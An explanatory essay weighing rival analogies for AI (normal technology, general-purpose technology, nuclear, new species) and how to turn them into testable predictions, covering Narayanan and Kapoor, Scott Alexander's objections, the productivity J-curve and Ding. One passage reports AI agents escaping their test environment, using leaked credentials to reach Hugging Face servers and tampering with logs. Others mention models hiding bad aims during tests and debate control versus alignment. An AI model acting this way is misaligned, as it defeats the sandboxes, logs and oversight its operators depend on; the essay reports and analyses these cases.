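# What rival analogies for AI predict, and how the record since 2020 compares

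## How an analogy can be turned into a testable prediction

People who disagree about artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it to different things, such as electricity, the internet, nuclear weapons or a new species. Such a comparison is a *framing*, which expresses a view of what kind of thing AI is and therefore what to expect from it. *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), an episode of the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show, placed the question of what kind of technology AI is at the centre of the American debate.

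A *model* is the trained program at the core of an AI product such as ChatGPT. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training the model on data. An *agent* is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to work through multi-step tasks with little supervision. *Benchmarks* are fixed sets of scored test tasks that developers use to compare models. *Frontier AI* loosely means the most capable models of the day. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) defines it more narrowly as highly capable general models whose abilities could pose a severe risk to public safety. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot recall it after release.

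### The four framings

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor introduced the *normal-technology framing* in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They regard AI as a powerful tool that people can keep under control and whose economic and social effects will take decades to arrive. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor.

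The *general-purpose technology* framing groups AI with the few technologies that are used across most of the economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Electricity is the usual example. *Making sense of the AI revolution*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who sees AI as much closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a weapon.

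The *nuclear framing* compares advanced AI to nuclear weapons or nuclear power in its dangers, its strategic importance or the controls it needs. Proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, come from this framing.

People who accept the *new-species framing* expect advanced AI to act as an agent with its own aims, and perhaps to compete with humans. In *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe "a totally new species of intelligent life on Earth" whose goals will probably diverge from human ones.

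### Why lists of similarities settle little

The nuclear comparison shows how such disputes stall. Hatz reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works give much the same reasons for the comparison: both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, affect the balance of power and could do harm on a global scale. They also concede much the same differences: AI is software and hard to inspect, private companies lead its development, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement on the danger. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that AI has no separate peaceful mode, because a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help someone make a neurotoxin.

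Almost everything on both lists is true, so neither side has to concede anything. The debate lacks a rule for deciding which resemblances matter. The word "nuclear" also covers too many things. Some of the works Hatz reviewed draw on the physicists of the 1940s, others on arms control treaties, and others on the safety rules of power stations. And nuclear history happened only once, so it is hard to tell which of its patterns are general and which were accidents.

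New events do not end the argument either, because people describe them in the language of the framing they already hold. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, discusses a case in which AI agents got past the barriers around their test environment, used leaked credentials to reach the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tampered with logs. The press wrote of breakouts and rogue agency, language that Sinha objects to as anthropomorphic. The facts fit both a story about an escaped creature and one about badly secured software.

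Richards Heuer met the same difficulty in intelligence work. His *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for CIA analysts. Its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* warns that an analyst who starts from a favourite explanation will find plenty of support for it and fail to notice that most of this support fits the other explanations equally well.

A better procedure might help. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments that leading proponents and critics of AI made on the Lex Fridman podcast, traces their disputes mainly to different causal models and forecasts, and less to moral conflict. If so, they disagree mostly about what will happen, and people can write those predictions down beforehand.

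### From resemblance to prediction

The procedure has four steps, and electricity is a convenient case on which to try them.

*Testing an analogy requires naming the feature it rests on.* "AI is like electricity" could mean that AI will be cheap, that it will be everywhere, or that customers will buy it from a few large suppliers. Narayanan and Kapoor instead rely on the delay before electricity raised productivity. They cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electrification hardly showed in the productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station.

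*State the mechanism that the feature implies.* Factory owners gained little from electric power until they had redesigned whole factories around the production line, changed how they hired and trained workers, and given them more autonomy. They could discover these arrangements only by experiment. If AI works the same way, a better model does little to shorten the wait for gains, because the delay comes from firms working out how to reorganize.

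*The prediction needs a dated, measurable outcome.* The mechanism implies that intensive use will lag far behind access. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use and the changes in work and organisation this requires, takes decades and will stay slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A forecaster could predict that the share of working hours will still be below 10% at the end of 2027. That threshold is an illustration, and Narayanan and Kapoor did not set it.

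*A fair test requires knowing what the rivals predict for the same measure.* People who expect AI to transform most office work within two or three years should predict a figure well above 10%. But someone who holds the new-species framing might accept 10%, since a belief about the goals of future AI systems implies little about office hours in 2027. The same prediction can therefore test an analogy against one rival but not another.

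The first step, choosing the relevant feature, needs more care than it usually gets, because nuclear analogies alone can yield three different predictions. If the relevant feature of nuclear weapons is that they need scarce materials which governments can guard, the analogy predicts that few states and companies will hold the most dangerous AI capabilities, since advanced chips would be the scarce input. If the relevant feature is the arms race, it predicts that rival powers will hurry and neglect safety. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that accidents with civilian AI should be compared to those in nuclear power, which saw no arms race. Nuclear power accidents did their damage locally and provoked a backlash that held the industry back in many countries, so this comparison predicts a similar pattern for AI.

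Published tests often stop partway through the third step. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) offers five ways to tell whether AI continues the pattern of earlier technologies or breaks with it. One is to check whether simple rules relating a model's performance to its computing power and data keep working or fail abruptly across many fields. Another is to check whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. These are sensible questions, but the paper sets no date for answering them and no figure for "overwhelmed", so two readers could give opposite answers about the same year.

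It also matters who made the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. If either prediction fails, they were wrong. The 10% threshold above is only an inference from their analogy, so if it fails, the mistake may belong to whoever drew the inference.

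### Diagnostic predictions and likelihood ratios

A *diagnostic prediction* is one to which rival framings give clearly different probabilities, so that the outcome favours one of them. A prediction can be precise, dated and correct without being diagnostic. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives the example of a high temperature, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness it is, because so many illnesses cause one. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an observation favours one framing over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first framing divided by its probability under the second.

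Take two framings, A and B, and assume that exactly one of them is right. A reader considers B three times as likely as A, so the odds on A are 1 to 3, or 25%. Now an outcome occurs that had a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and the rule for revising the odds is a multiplication:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio = 1/3 × 9 = 3

The odds on A are now 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If the outcome had not occurred, the ratio would have been 0.1 / 0.9, and the odds on A would have dropped to 1 to 27, a probability below 4%.

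By comparison, an outcome with a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.7 under B has a ratio of about 1.14. It moves the odds on A from 1:3 to roughly 1:2.6, which raises A's probability by less than three percentage points. It would take seventeen independent outcomes of this sort to match the single strong one. In practice such outcomes are seldom independent, since ten surveys of AI use mostly measure the same trend.

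Skillful Reasoning's *Probabilistic Models of Evidence* stresses that a likelihood ratio shows only which of two hypotheses the evidence favours, and both may be bad. Probabilities of 0.009 and 0.001 also give a ratio of 9, although the outcome should have astonished anyone who held either framing. A person's final estimate also depends on their starting one. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in which worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Expressed as odds, these estimates are about 200 times apart, so a single ratio of 9 would leave most of the gap.

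The weakest part of this method is the source of its probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor say they have not tried to put numbers on their own, and they doubt that probabilities of AI catastrophe have any sound basis. A figure such as 0.9 is the judgement of whoever makes the comparison. That person can usually defend the claim that an outcome was much more likely under one framing than another, but can rarely justify a probability to two decimal places.

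### The four measures

Four measures allow a comparison across all the framings. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends working across the rows of such a table, considering each item of evidence under every hypothesis before moving to the next. Reading down a single column first tends to make people favor their own theory. The cells below are empty because the predictions depend on the case for each framing.

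| Measure | What it covers | Normal technology | General-purpose technology | Nuclear | New species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption speed | How fast people and firms take AI into regular use, and how intensively | | | | |
| Incident patterns | What kinds of recorded events there are in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm | | | | |
| Capability jumps | Whether advances come that are much larger than the earlier trend would have produced in the same time | | | | |
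| Proliferation | How quickly an advanced capability spreads to more states, companies or individuals | | | | |

### Hazards

The most obvious danger is a prediction written after the fact. Philosophers of science distinguish prediction from accommodation, where a theory's author already knew the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a long dispute over whether evidence counts for more when a theory predicted it. Douglas and Magnus note in *State of the field* that when a scientist passes off data she already has as a successful prediction, people take her to be claiming more support than she has. The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on when a prediction was made, but a person who knows the outcome tends to remember it as likely under the framing they favour. Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in 2025 and could draw on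 everything that happened between 2020 and 2024, so a good fit with those years is weaker evidence than a good fit with 2026.

Some framings are also loose enough to fit nearly any result. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, concede that many readers find their thesis almost tautological, and add that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of it. A reviewer for the legal site Jotwell observes that the phrase "can contain multitudes". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, objects that the broad automation Narayanan foresees would be highly abnormal. This criticism is fair of the label but less so of the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even from rapidly improving models, so a jump in capability is only weak evidence against their theory, whereas rapid adoption in hospitals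 or courts would be strong evidence against it.

The new-species framing has a similar gap. Some of those who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, think that a system with bad aims would behave well in tests and wait to act on those aims. If so, good behaviour is about as likely under this framing as under its rivals. Heuer's chapter applies the same reasoning to enemy deception: a well-planned deception leaves little evidence, so the lack of evidence does not refute it. This reasoning is sound, but it gives no testable prediction unless holders of the framing name a behaviour they expect to see by a certain date.

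Some measures are poor proxies for the claim being tested. GPT-4, a model from the company OpenAI, reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at, and hardly tests the judgement that legal practice requires. They object similarly to a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, which defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040, but that forecast is weak evidence about whether machines will replace professionals. The AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so a rise in its figures may reflect more harm or only more news coverage.

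Finally, the framings are not mutually exclusive. Odds of 3 to 1 translate into 75% and 25% only if exactly one of A and B is right, as in the worked example. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, so two of the four framings already overlap. Makrehchi holds that AI resembles nuclear technology in its extreme risks and earlier computing in its typical effects. This may well be correct, but it makes scoring harder, because years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about extreme risks. Suppose one framing implied a 2% chance of catastrophe every year and its rival none. Six years without a catastrophe would have a probability of 0.89 under the first and 1 under the second, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 in the rival's favour. Comparing specific, contradictory claims instead of labels avoids the overlap. For example, "most firms will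 need decades to reorganise around AI" and "most firms will have done so by 2030" cannot both be true, even though AI can be both a "normal technology" and a "general-purpose technology".

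## The case for AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call this view a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They offer it as an alternative to the expectation of superintelligence. They present their prediction as the median outcome and acknowledge that they cannot be certain of it.

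### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages that people often lump together as "AI progress". Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through society. They think that AI's benefits and harms come mostly from its use. However fast invention became, the effects would therefore still arrive slowly, because each later stage has its own speed limit.

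Narayanan and Kapoor's case for limits on invention is the most tentative part of their argument, and the part the rest depends on least. AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and for decades they neglected the neural networks that today's systems are built on. A study of citations in 241 subjects found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that these limits might be removed by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build still better ones.

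Innovation is slower when developers have to learn from the real world. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data for improving the software. That loop took over two decades because developers could not safely put large numbers of unfinished cars on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor call the underlying problem the capability-reliability gap, meaning that a system may perform a task well in a demonstration and still fail too often for anyone to depend on it. Much of what firms know is also unwritten, so developers have to learn it sector by sector. Some knowledge comes only from experiments on people, such as drug trials, which societies have good reason to limit.

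On adoption, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" draws on their earlier list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most of these systems still used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. Safety is a major reason. A sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, a supplier of hospital software, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Outside such high-stakes work, adoption still takes time because people have to change their habits and firms have to reorganise, as they did with electricity.

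### Intelligence and power

The other half of the argument concerns control. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that intelligence is a poor guide to it. Modern humans are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but have far more power because of their knowledge and tools. They see AI as another tool, so they compare AI working alone with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent.

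Narayanan and Kapoor split the feared loss of control into two steps. Rising capability first gives AI systems power, and powerful systems then escape human control. People who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they put their hopes in *alignment*, the effort to make a system's aims match what its developers or users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising, but they want to stop capable systems from gaining power. They propose mostly familiar methods from engineering and computer security, such as audits, automatic shut-offs and giving each system access only to what its task requires.

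"AI as Normal Technology" also predicts that organisations will test systems on minor work before trusting them with anything important. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

This is the part of the case most open to challenge, because it depends on how organisations will behave when handing power to AI is profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a constant temptation to let AI complete larger tasks without oversight. They answer that badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable, which gives businesses a reason to control it, and that regulation can cover the cases where this incentive fails.

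### What they predicted

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay contains these predictions:

- AI's transformative economic and social effects will take decades.
- Diffusion will stay slow in tasks where errors have serious consequences.
- There will be no sudden automation of a large part of the economy, and the effects will reach different sectors at different times.
- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interest.
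- A growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, and market forces will drive most of this change.
- Companies may race to cut corners on safety, but these races will be specific to sectors and regulators can stop them.
- Automation of AI research will grow gradually, without a single moment at which self-improvement takes off.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses the self-driving industry as the main evidence for its prediction about races that sacrifice safety. Waymo, which the paper describes as cautious, leads the industry. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after a notoriously lax approach to safety. The paper gives social media as a counterexample, because harms there are hard to trace to a product and neither markets nor regulators have done much to correct the companies. It excludes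 military AI from its analysis.

None of these predictions has a numerical threshold or a deadline shorter than "decades". The closest Narayanan and Kapoor came to a dated forecast was five months later, when they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the world of 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025".

Narayanan and Kapoor did not forecast the number or kind of AI incidents, so the predictions here are inferences from their view. If they are right, most incidents should come from products in use, have ordinary causes such as poor testing, and harm a single firm or sector. Safety should improve where victims can trace the harm to a product, as in transport, and improve slowly where they cannot. Deceptive behaviour by models would not contradict their view, since they accept that researchers have observed some and they regard it as an engineering problem.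 It would be strong evidence against their view if a system gained substantial power against its operators' wishes and ordinary safeguards failed to stop it.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that governments cannot confine powerful AI to a few holders, because the know-how is already widespread, states and rich firms can easily afford the training, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost. This implies that advanced capabilities will reach many holders despite export controls, though the paper gives no timetable. The paper also argues that defenders will benefit from the same tools, for instance by finding flaws in their own software before attackers do, which implies that harm will not rise in step with proliferation. It makes this conditional on the balance between attack and defence staying as it was. A lasting advantage for attackers would therefore count against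 the paper's argument, but fast proliferation alone would not.

### Scott Alexander's objections

The writer and doctor Scott Alexander replied on behalf of his colleagues at the AI Futures Project in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress to superintelligence, two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Alexander disputes six of the essay's claims and expects AI to begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years.

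Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). They declined to go through his points one by one because they felt his reply "mostly talks past us". They thought he had misidentified the points that the disagreement depends on. But they answered some of his arguments and restated positions that bear on others.

Alexander says that "AI as Normal Technology" studies the most cautious adopters, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their institutions' involvement. He also cites Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. The company took it down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

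Narayanan and Kapoor reply that diffusion depends on how much people use a product and for what, not on whether it is available. In surveys by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

The two sets of figures are compatible, because a doctor can consult ChatGPT about a patient once without handing over the decision. But Alexander also makes a stronger argument, which the reply largely doesn't address. His scenario requires early adoption only by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know their own products well, so the kind of delays seen in hospitals would hardly slow them. He adds that the military relies on civilian AI firms, which makes it hard to leave military AI out of a discussion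 of arms races.

His second objection is that the speed limits may not last. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have needed two decades only because current AI learns inefficiently from data. If future systems learn as efficiently as people, the slow loop disappears. He agrees that self-improvement would be gradual in the mathematical sense, but says a continuous curve can still be extremely steep.

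Narayanan and Kapoor answer that recursive self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems, and better technical design cannot remove them. They also thought the field was nowhere near achieving it. The argument about obstacles is convincing for medicine, where a trial takes years however well the drug is designed, but less so for software, where developers can build, test and release a product with few physical delays.

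The sharpest misunderstanding concerned superintelligence, which Alexander defends as both meaningful and possible. He sees no reason why forecasting ability should be limited to the human level. Someone writing in 1980 would have set the limit at the level of professional pundits, before the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters" who did better and before websites began combining many people's estimates. He adds that evolution never selected for accuracy in forecasting contests.

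Narayanan and Kapoor say they never tied human ability to biology. Better data, training and tools can all improve human forecasts and so raise the human limit. They claim that forecasting differs from chess because computation alone gives no decisive advantage, and skilled teams with simple tools can extract nearly all the available information.

The clarification that advances in AI can improve both sides of the comparison is fair, but it makes the prediction harder to test. If the human team may use the newest model, AI alone can win only if the humans add nothing or hinder it. A proper test would have to fix beforehand which tools the humans may use. The essay specified "simple automated tools", and the prediction is much bolder if that restriction holds.

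Alexander's fourth objection is to the claim that people can control AI without aligning it. He agrees that control is valuable while systems are near human level, but he compares relying on it against a far more capable AI to relying on ordinary web security against a national intelligence agency. He adds that spy agencies, which have good computer security, still need to know whether their own agents are loyal. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor do not answer this comparison directly. They repeat that control without alignment is possible and does not seem especially hard. That follows if they are right that AI will not greatly exceed people equipped with AI, so the dispute over control depends on the dispute over superintelligence.

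The remaining two objections concern policy, and the guide does not answer either directly. Narayanan and Kapoor had contrasted catastrophic misalignment with nuclear war, calling misalignment a "speculative" risk because the true risk might be zero and research could show whether it is. Alexander replies that estimates of the risk of nuclear war also vary widely, and that in early 2020 many people dismissed a COVID-19 pandemic as unproven when they should have prepared for it. He also argues that a danger 50 years away still deserves some preparation now, and complains that he could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to commit to a timeline. The guide does explain why they refuse to describe 2035 or 2045. They think such scenarios are meaningful only to people who already share the worldview behind *AI 2027*.

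### Whether the view can fail

Narayanan and Kapoor have made their thesis hard to refute in its most general form. They say its core is the causal chain from capability to social effect, and that no specific effect is essential to it. This can seem tautological, since few people would deny that technologies matter when people use them. Model releases, whether disappointing or impressive, come too early in the chain to test the thesis.

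"AI as Normal Technology" calls its view as much a prescription as a prediction, which also makes the view harder to test. If hospitals let AI systems prescribe drugs without supervision in 2028, that would count as a failed prediction, even if defenders of the view said the hospitals had ignored good advice, because the essay explicitly predicts that diffusion will stay slow in high-consequence tasks.

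That prediction offers the best test. "AI as Normal Technology", the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, reported no sign of rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it, and called the adoption rate "a key metric to track". The essay set no threshold, but as an illustration, the prediction would have failed if half of American doctors were acting on AI diagnoses without checking them by 2029, regardless of the total number of chatbot users.

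Narayanan and Kapoor have proposed another test. They plan to develop their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which evaluates AI agents, into a system that warns when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. Once agents pass such a threshold, it will be possible to seriously test the claim that non-technical barriers will hold back the effects. Until then, slow effects might mean that the agents are not good enough.

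*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* concedes most clearly in a footnote that its whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. The main text adds that if the worldview is wrong, it is probably wrong as a whole, because its parts depend on one another.

Slow change over the next few years would only slightly support the normal-technology view. Alexander's window of two to ten years runs to about 2035, so slow change in 2026 would fit his forecast just as well. The Substack writer oliviahelens identifies a related gap in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. She says the reasoning goes from gradual effects to continuity with past technologies, and then to the conclusion that AI is normal. A technology could spread gradually and still differ from earlier ones in how hard it is to control.

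### Restatements in 2026

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. The 2025 guide made a broader claim, applying the thesis even to a world with self-improving AI. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but in Seoul Narayanan called it achievable in the lab and asked his audience to suppose that it arrived within a year.

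Narayanan did not change his forecast of the consequences. He distinguished recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argued that none of them implies any other. A company might claim self-improvement for a system that only tries many small changes and keeps the ones that work, which is far from replacing the world's AI researchers. He said that today's models are already capable enough to transform the economy, but that removing the barriers to using them will take a couple of decades, so nothing a company achieves in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

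The keynote also included new evidence for the capability-reliability gap. Narayanan's team at Princeton University tested models that three leading companies had released over about 24 months. To assess reliability, the team measured whether an agent gives consistent results, copes with small changes in its surroundings, recognises its own failures and avoids irreversible damage. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Accuracy alone can mislead because it doesn't measure consistency. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, so a firm could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, which would make it almost useless for unsupervised work.

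These results help explain why firms hesitate to automate, but they are in tension with the claim that the barriers lie outside the lab. Narayanan lists reliability, along with regulation and unwritten professional knowledge, among the problems that the next model release will not solve. Yet reliability depends partly on the model, and he suggests training models differently for automation than for collaboration. Developers have a better chance of removing this barrier themselves than any of the others. If they do, any delay that remains must be due to the other barriers.

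In October 2026 The Ezra Klein Show interviewed Narayanan in an episode whose title came from the essay's distinction between intelligence and power. The show introduced his view as the claim that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for their history to be a guide.

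## The case for AI as a general-purpose technology

Economists call the most far-reaching of those past technologies *general-purpose technologies*. They often shorten the term to GPT, which is unrelated to the GPT in OpenAI's model names. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the three standard conditions in 1995: pervasive use, continuing improvement and complementary invention, meaning new products and methods that build on the technology.

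Each part of the definition implies a prediction about AI. Pervasive use means that farms, builders and hospitals, as well as software firms, should come to rely on AI. If the gains in 2040 still came only from programming and marketing, AI would be an important but narrower technology. The economists Jovanovic and Rousseau take continuing improvement to include falling costs, so a long stall in the quality and price of models would count against the framing. Complementary invention is the most demanding condition. The usual example is the factories that engineers redesigned around electric power. AI should likewise lead other industries to invent things that would be pointless without it, such as a laboratory laid out around experiments that a model selects.

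Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, judged that AI could meet all three conditions for a general-purpose technology. That alone is weak evidence about timing, because economists have applied the term broadly. Richard Lipsey and colleagues included the waterwheel, lasers, the internet and even mass production. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, worried that the concept "may be getting out of hand". The expectation of a forty-year wait comes from one case, electricity.

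### Why electrification took so long

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on Paul David's account of electrification. He published it in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity, as Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts. He and Gavin Wright later measured total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined inputs of labour and capital. In American manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

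A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine, which turned overhead shafts connected to the machines by belts. At first, owners used electricity in much the same way. Under "group drive", a motor turned one section of shafting and all the machines attached to it. Under "unit drive", which spread in the 1920s, each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order in which materials moved through the plant. Factories could have a single storey and lighter walls, since the walls no longer supported the shafting. A firm could also alter one department without stopping the others.

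Most owners had good reason to wait, because their old plants still worked and replacing them did not pay. David and Wright also point to causes outside the factory. The real price of power fell substantially after 1914–1917, as large regional utilities overtook factories' own generators. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages had risen 50 to 70% relative to other prices in a decade. Employers hired more selectively and kept workers longer, which suited plants that depended on reliable staff. Investment was also high, so firms were building new factories anyway.

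Forty years is therefore a poor estimate of the wait for AI's gains. Firms seldom have to demolish a building to adopt AI, which could shorten the wait, but they cannot count on cheap power, scarce labour and an investment boom arriving together. The history better supports a prediction about how widely the gains will spread. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 manufacturing groups in the 1920s, and the exception had already grown unusually fast in the previous decade. The economist Arnold Harberger compared such broad growth to yeast, which makes everything rise together, and contrasted it with mushrooms, which appear in scattered places. He found the mushroom pattern in the American economy of the 1970s and 1980s. If AI follows electricity, its gains should eventually spread across most industries.

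### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain why productivity statistics can look worse while firms are making good use of a new technology. A firm that adopts AI has to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and build software. The results have lasting value, but national accounts mostly don't record them as investment. The statistics therefore include the labour spent on reorganising but omit most of what it produces.

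A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. In year 1, 20 of them stop making goods and redesign the business around AI. In year 2 they return to their old jobs, and from then on the new procedures add 3 units to each year's output. The example holds the firm's underlying efficiency constant to isolate the measurement error.

| Year | Goods produced | Value of reorganisation work | Measured productivity | Productivity with reorganisation counted |
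|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 2 and after | 103 | 0 | 103 | 100 |

In year 1 measured productivity falls by 20%, although the workers are as productive as before. In year 2 it jumps by almost 29%, which is equally misleading. The extra 3 units are the return on an asset worth 20 that the statistics omit. At a discount rate of 15%, 3 units a year forever are worth 20, so the firm has broken even. Any real improvement from AI would come on top of these figures.

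For a whole economy, with one type of capital, the error in productivity growth is:

true growth − measured growth = (m − 1) × s × (growth of investment − growth of capital stock)

Here *m* is the combined value of a dollar of visible investment and the hidden assets that accompany it, and *s* is visible investment as a share of output. Suppose *m* is 4 and *s* is 1%. If investment grows by 40% a year and the capital stock by 20%, the statistics understate productivity growth by 0.6 percentage points. If investment growth later slows to 5% while the stock still grows by 15%, the statistics overstate productivity growth by 0.3 points. The error disappears once investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate.

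Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked whether AI could already explain the slowdown in American growth, from 2.72% a year in 2000–2007 to 2.17% in 2010–2017. For AI to explain it, companies would have needed about $107 billion of hidden investment in 2017, or 2.7 to 4.1 times their visible spending on AI. The researchers considered this plausible, since an earlier study had valued a dollar of computer capital at up to about $12, but they doubted that AI explained much of the slowdown before 2017. The evidence for computers is stronger. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) calculated in the published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* that American productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official level if the hidden assets tied to hardware and software were counted.

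Their method infers hidden assets from stock prices, so a bubble in AI shares would look like a wave of successful reorganisation. The theory also predicts weak productivity growth in a general-purpose technology's first years, but a technology that never raised productivity much would produce the same figures. The economist Robert Gordon viewed the digital technologies of the 2010s that way. Until the upturn is due, productivity figures therefore do little to distinguish the two explanations. Comparing firms could help sooner, because those that reorganised first should also recover first.

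### Ding's diffusion marathon

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies the same history to competition between states. He argues that economic leadership passes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely, even if another country invented it. Germany had the leading chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States applied basic chemical processes across more industries. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American firms spread computers through more of their economy. Ding attributes such differences largely to education that produces many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

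In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding argues that American security circles are preparing for a sprint to artificial general intelligence when the real contest is a "diffusion marathon". He told the South China Morning Post, in *China vs. USA* (2026), that the marathon lasts decades and has no obvious finish line. Success depends on whether small and medium-sized businesses in Qinghai or Iowa can use what the leading laboratories invent.

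In his testimony to a Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) gave figures for what he calls China's diffusion deficit. He divided the indicators of the 2020 Global Innovation Index into those that measure innovation and those that measure diffusion, such as links between universities and businesses. China's average world rank was 13.8 on the innovation indicators, close to the American 11.9, but 47.2 on the diffusion indicators, where the United States averaged 26.9. American firms also used cloud computing at more than twice the Chinese rate in 2018. These figures predate ChatGPT, and they measure the ability to absorb technology in general rather than AI in particular.

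Ding predicted from them that China was much less likely to sustain its rise than its record of invention suggested. In 2025 he still considered the United States well placed to win the race to diffuse AI. But by early 2026 he had told the South China Morning Post that the Trump administration had done far more harm than good to the country's ability to win it. His forecast therefore depends on American policy, and it has no date or threshold.

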